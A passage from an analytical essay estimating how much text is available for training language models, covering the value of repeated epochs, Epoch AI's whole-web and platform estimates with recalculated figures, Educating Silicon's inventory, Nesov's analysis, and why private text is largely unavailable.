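U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* sets how quickly repeats lose value, and they estimated it at about 15. Dividing D′ by U gives the multiplier, which is 3.7 after four epochs and 10.5 after sixteen, and cannot exceed 16. Villalobos and colleagues started with a possible gain of 3 to 15 times, then lowered the upper limit to 5 because a higher gain would need an inefficient number of epochs. The formula gives multipliers of 3 to 5 after about three to six epochs.

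The formula also wrongly implies that extra epochs never do harm. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens and found that, with more epochs, its loss first fell and then rose as the model began to memorise its data. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen the same rise in some of their runs and left most of those runs out of the fit.

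Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly. For each model size they trained models on increasing amounts of new text, which gave them a curve of loss against data. They could then take a model trained on repeated text and read off how much new text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. As the number of epochs rose, the average value of all the repeated tokens fell, reaching one half at about

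R_c ≈ 2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

epochs, where the token count includes repeats. The multiplier follows from their definition. After R_c epochs, the first pass counts in full and each of the other R_c − 1 passes counts for half on average, so

multiplier = 1 + (R_c − 1) ÷ 2

At 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the most compute-efficient ratio when text is plentiful, R_c is about 5.5 and the multiplier about 3.3. Developers often use far more text per parameter. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15T tokens, or 214 per parameter. At that ratio, R_c is about 9.8 and the multiplier about 5.4. Both multipliers are in or near Epoch AI's range of 3 to 5. Combined with its other central values, they give an effective stock of about 340T and 550T tokens.

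Stopping at half value is arbitrary but reasonable. When Chai and Xiong used their fitted curves to find the best way to train on a fixed amount of text, loss stopped improving after 5.3 to 6.1 epochs, close to R_c. They could check this only at around 20 tokens per parameter, so the 5.4 multiplier has less support than the 3.3 multiplier.

The best number of epochs depends on model size. With 1 billion distinct tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of distinct text grew in step with the model, the best number stayed near 4 for web text. A developer that had already used all the good text on the web would have no more to add, so each larger model would benefit from fewer repeats. Computer code, which is more predictable than prose, lost value faster with repetition.

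Better training methods, however, let models gain more from repeated text. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small and discourages memorising. Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual setting. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that stopped improving after 8 epochs over 1 billion tokens. Processing fewer documents at a time extended this to 20 epochs, and further changes, including regrouping the documents before each pass, extended it to 32. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second training task in which some of the input words are hidden, and estimated that this helped as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

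These gains require much more computing and sometimes much more time. Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model would need more than 20 years to get nearly all the benefit from 10T distinct tokens with the methods that worked best. Those methods use small batches, which leave little work to share among processors.

All of these experiments used small models. The formula for R_c comes from models with 23 to 361 million parameters, and even Muennighoff and colleagues used at most 178 billion distinct tokens. In its central estimate, Epoch AI assumes that repetition will help as much with about 100 trillion tokens of good text, more than 500 times the largest amount tested in these studies.

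## How much text lies beyond the indexed web, and what do other analysts estimate?

Search engines can't read most of what people write on Facebook, in WhatsApp groups or by email. Epoch AI also estimated the amount of this text, starting from the people who write it. It puts the whole web at 3,100T tokens, six times its figure for the indexed web. Other analysts' totals range from 60T to about 2,000T, largely because they count different things.

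Counting pages would not measure how much text lies beyond the indexed web. Allison (2025), in *CC as % of the web?*, asked Common Crawl's mailing list what share of the open web the archive covers. Henry S. Thompson replied that it was 0%, "to quite a few decimal places". Sites now generate most pages on request and adapt them to the visitor's cookies, country and so on, so the number of possible pages is unlimited even though people have typed a finite amount of text.

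### Counting people instead of pages

Villalobos and colleagues start by estimating that people uploaded between 180T and 500T tokens of text in 2024. They say the range comes from the user statistics of large platforms but don't show the calculation. The range is at least plausible, since it works out to 70 to 200 words per person per day for about 5.5 billion internet users. It excludes AI-written text. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day at the time, or about 46T tokens a year.

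They then assume that the average user writes the same amount every year, so each year's text is proportional to the number of users. The total up to year y is

S(y) = D × ∫ N(x) ÷ N(2024) dx, from x = 1950 to y

N(x) = H(x) × σ(0.15 × (x − 2016))

D is the text uploaded in 2024, N the number of internet users and H the world population. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that puts the share of people online at almost none in 1950, half in 2016 and 77% in 2024. With these constants and the actual population figures, the integral up to 2024 comes to between 11 and 12, which means people have uploaded 11 to 12 times as much text as they did in 2024, about two thirds of that total in the last ten years. If D is 300T, the geometric midpoint of the range, the total is about 3,500T. The published median is 3,100T, with an interval of 1,900T to 5,200T.

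The formula doesn't subtract text that has disappeared. If 5% of all text disappeared each year, a rate well within the range for broken links, the total would be about 30% lower, at around 2,100T. The formula also assumes constant output per user. Twitter data offer some support for this, as the number of tweets per user hardly changed between 2012 and 2020, but the assumption may not hold for Facebook.

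### The check by platform

As a check, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on four platforms and divided each figure by the platform's share of web traffic to estimate the text on the whole web. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who each write an average of one post and five comments a month. In a sample of 70,000 posts and 200,000 comments, posts averaged 60 tokens and comments 26. The researchers estimated that this adds up to 10T tokens a year, or 100T over ten years. Facebook gets 3.6% of web traffic, and 100T ÷ 0.036 is about 2,800T, which they round to 3,000T. The geometric mean of the four whole-web estimates is 760T.

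Several of the printed inputs don't multiply to the printed results:

| Platform | Tokens per year, as printed | Recalculated | Share of traffic | Implied total, as printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 10T | 6.8T | 3.6% | 3,000T | 1,900T |
| Instagram | 0.8T | 0.4T | 1.5% | 580T | 280T |
| Twitter | 1.5T | 1.0T | 1.3% | 1,370T | 920T |
| Reddit | 0.075T | 0.005T | 0.44% | 140T | 8T |
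| Geometric mean | | | | 760T | 250T |

The paper also converts Instagram's 66,000 posts a minute to about 100 million a year, when the correct figure is about 95 million a day. The largest discrepancy is in the Reddit estimate. The paper gives 60,000 posts and 500,000 comments a day, which at its own average lengths make 4.9 billion tokens a year, but it reports 75 billion. The daily counts are probably wrong, because half a million comments is very few for a site with tens of millions of daily users. If Reddit's printed total is right and the other three are recalculated, the mean is about 510T, which matches the estimate for the indexed web only by coincidence. The researchers expect these figures to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, and the drop from 760T to 510T is well within that range.

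The assumption that text is proportional to traffic matters far more. If it were true, all four platforms would give the same total, but even the printed totals range from 140T to 3,000T. Facebook has about 28T tokens for each percentage point of traffic, compared with 1.4T for Reddit. Much of the web's traffic goes to search engines and video sites, where people write little, so scaling up from a site where they write a lot overestimates the total. The researchers included Reddit, a public site that search engines index, as a sanity check. Without it, the mean of the printed totals would be 1,300T.

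Dividing by a share of all web traffic should give the text on all websites, including indexed ones. But the paper treats the 760T as text outside the index and adds the indexed web to it, which counts some text twice. It rounds closed platforms, messaging apps and the upper estimate for the indexed web to roughly 1,000T each, which again adds up to 3,000T. Using 510T for the indexed web and 760T for the platforms instead gives about 2,300T. Both totals for the "whole web" include a large share of private messages, which were never on a web page.

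### Messages and email

Meta's messaging apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and the average length in a sample of 6 million WhatsApp messages was 5.66 words. Villalobos and colleagues convert this to 4.5 tokens, apparently by multiplying by 0.8 words per token instead of dividing. The correct figure is 7.1, which raises the yearly total from 165T to about 260T tokens. This mistake matters more than most of the others because messages make up so much of the total. With the correction, 1,000T tokens of messages accumulate in less than four years instead of six.

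For email, they start from over 300 billion messages received per day, assume 10% are unique, and allow 50 words for each. That gives 625T tokens, which they compare with the total for closed platforms. But the 625T covers only one year of email, while the platform totals cover a decade or more. Five years of email at that rate would come to about 3,100T, as much as the estimate for the whole web. That estimate does not seem to include email.

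### Educating Silicon's inventory

In May 2024 the site Educating Silicon published an inventory of the world's text, source by source. These are its main entries:

| Source | Tokens | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality web text | 60T–160T | A guess, explained below |
| All books | 21T | 180 million titles of 90,000 words |
| Academic articles | 1T | 180 million articles of 4,500 words |
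| Public code | 0.8T | Size of an existing dataset |
| Private code | 20T | 1 to 3 trillion lines ever written, 10 tokens each |
| US federal court documents | 2.7T | Over 1 billion documents of about nine pages |
| Twitter | 11T | 375 million tweets a day by people, six words each, for ten years |
| Weibo | 38T | As many posts as Twitter, but six times as long |
| Facebook | 140T | 6 trillion posts of 17.5 words |
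| Speech on YouTube and TikTok | 12T | 14.7 billion and 250 billion videos, about a fifth of them with useful speech |
| Stored messages | 650T | 100 billion sent a day, three quarters of them stored, for three years |
| Stored email | 1,200T | 11 billion unique emails a day, kept for five years |

Books hold much less text than the web. Google's 40 million scanned books come to 4.8T tokens. The average length of a book is uncertain, because one DeepMind paper gives 120,000 tokens and another implies 167,000. At the higher figure, all the books ever published would hold about 30T tokens.

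The web figure is the weakest in the inventory. The author first assumed that Common Crawl contained most of the useful text on web pages. FineWeb's 15T tokens would then cover the English part, and Common Crawl's share of English implied about 18T of similar quality in other languages. After several readers pointed out that Common Crawl is far from complete, the author added a guess of 30T to 75T more tokens in English, or 65T to 160T in all languages. The English guess is two to five times the size of FineWeb, and the larger range scales it up for other languages. The author called the reasoning "extremely crude", had no count of the good pages that Google and Bing have and Common Crawl lacks, and asked readers for a better number.

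The inventory's range of 60T to 160T seems to cover only this addition. Including the 33T from Common Crawl would raise it to about 100T to 190T, which fits the author's conclusion that all high-quality public text might total 100T to 200T. These figures also include FineWeb's duplicates, which make up roughly three quarters of its text. If the rest of the web has the same share of duplicates, removing them all would reduce the 100T to 190T to between 20T and 50T.

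Educating Silicon's estimate of 140T tokens for Facebook is close to Epoch AI's 100T, but the two rest on different assumptions. Facebook said in 2015 that it had 2 trillion searchable posts, or 0.9 per user per day, and Educating Silicon extends that rate to 2024. Epoch AI assumes one post per user per month. The totals are close because Epoch AI assumes longer posts and also counts comments. Educating Silicon suspects that people post far less than they used to. If so, Epoch AI underestimates what Facebook has stored, because it multiplies a recent year's text by ten.

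### Nesov's analysis and later estimates

In *Musings on Text Data Wall* (2024), Vladimir Nesov asked how large a training run the world's text could support. He assumed that a crawl of the web might find 250T tokens, that 100T tokens of natural text are worth keeping, and that a developer could train on the text worth keeping 20 times, for 2,000T tokens in all. That total treats repeated text as equal in value to new text. Under the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, 20 passes over 100T tokens are worth about 1,200T tokens of new text.

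Nesov also suggests that training five times on the best 50T tokens of a 250T-token crawl might work better than training once on all of it. By the same formula, five passes over 50T are equivalent to about 225T, so the text would be much better and the loss in quantity small. He cites an experiment in which Muennighoff and colleagues discarded the worse half of a dataset, trained twice on the rest, and got better results than from one pass over everything. Their models were far smaller than the ones he was considering.

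The best-known estimate from 2025 covers every kind of digital data, including sensor readings and financial transactions as well as text. Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, an essay for the American think tank IFP, say that the world has digitised 180 to 200 zettabytes of data. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes. The largest training set they could find, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, had 30T tokens, or about 180 terabytes, which is around a billionth of that total. At 4 bytes per token, Epoch AI's 3,100T tokens would take up 12 petabytes, about one part in 15 million of 180 zettabytes. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* uses a similar total to estimate that AI has used less than 0.01% of all data, so it is also of little use for estimating the amount of text.

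Alan D. Thompson (2026), in *Output per frontier AI model*, estimated that humanity produces 213T tokens a day, assuming 8 billion people at 20,000 words each. Educating Silicon estimates 150T a day, assuming 16,000 words each and excluding children too young to speak. Either daily total exceeds all the text in Common Crawl, but nearly all of these words are spoken and never recorded. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue gives a figure of 300T tokens for useful public text without a calculation, probably repeating Epoch AI's number.

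### Comparing the totals

| Estimate | Tokens | What it counts | Duplicates removed? | Low-quality text removed? | Repeated training included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Common Crawl | 130T | Text at unique addresses | Repeat captures only | No | No |
| Epoch AI, indexed web | 510T | Pages in Google's index | No | No | No |
| Epoch AI, effective stock | 300T | Useful text in the indexed web | Roughly | Yes | Yes |
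| Epoch AI, platform check | 760T | Text on websites, scaled up from four platforms | No | No | No |
| Epoch AI, whole web | 3,100T | All text that people have uploaded | No | No | No |
| Educating Silicon, web | 60T–160T | Good web text | Partly | Yes | No |
| Educating Silicon, all text | about 2,000T | Public text, social media, messages and email | Partly | Partly | No |
| Nesov, natural text | 100T | Text worth keeping (assumed) | Presumably | Yes | No |
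| Nesov, repeated | 2,000T | The same text, 20 times | Presumably | Yes | Yes |
| Trask and Strahm | not in tokens | 180–200 zettabytes of data of every kind | No | No | No |
| Thompson | 213T a day | All words, mostly spoken | No | No | No |

The estimates of useful public text are closer than they look. Epoch AI's 300T includes the benefit of training on the same text repeatedly. Without that benefit, its central estimate is about 100T, which equals Nesov's figure and falls inside Educating Silicon's range. This agreement is weak confirmation, since Nesov assumed his figure and Educating Silicon's range is partly a guess and includes duplicates. The two totals of 2,000T are unrelated.

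Estimates of all text, public and private, still disagree after adjusting for what they cover. Educating Silicon includes 1,200T of email, which Epoch AI's total seems to leave out, and counts only the good part of the web. Without the email, and with Epoch AI's 510T for the web, Educating Silicon's total would be about 1,350T, less than half of Epoch AI's 3,100T and below the bottom of its interval. One reason is that Educating Silicon counts just 190T for three social media platforms and nothing for any others, whereas Epoch AI scales up to the whole web. Another is how long messages are stored. The two sources nearly agree on messages per year, at about 260T for Epoch AI (after correcting its conversion) and 290T for Educating Silicon, but Educating Silicon assumes that companies keep three quarters of them for three years, and Epoch AI's total implies a longer period.

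They also disagree about how much email is unique. Epoch AI assumes 10%, and Educating Silicon about 3%, after removing spam and copies to several recipients. As a result, Epoch AI's estimate of 625T tokens a year is about two and a half times Educating Silicon's.

### Why most private text is unavailable

Consent is the most obvious obstacle to training on private text. People wrote their messages and emails for particular readers, and Villalobos and colleagues call training on such text a grave violation of privacy that would probably lead to lawsuits. A model might also reveal personal details to its users. Educating Silicon estimates that Google has around 400T tokens in Gmail, several times the useful text on the public web, but considers private data off limits to any responsible company. Meta reportedly used no user data to train Llama 3, although Mark Zuckerberg had boasted that the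 company has more of it than Common Crawl contains.

No single developer could use all of this text, because it belongs to many competing companies that have good reasons not to share it. Trask and Strahm point out that anyone who sells data hands over a copy, loses control of how the buyer uses it, and gains a competitor who could resell it. Large platforms earn more by keeping their data for advertising. Some also block crawlers. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Facebook blocks Common Crawl from most or all of its pages. Organisations' internal records are even more scattered. OpenMined gives the example of health data, which is split among hospitals, insurers, biobanks and patients.

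Much of the text may not be worth collecting. A typical WhatsApp message is six words long and makes little sense without the rest of the conversation. Villalobos and colleagues expect social media posts to be much worse for training than web pages, but they found little evidence on how useful messages would be. Developers pay for some private text, but they tend to look for specialised material. Willdepue estimates total spending with outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year, including both existing collections and new material written by experts.
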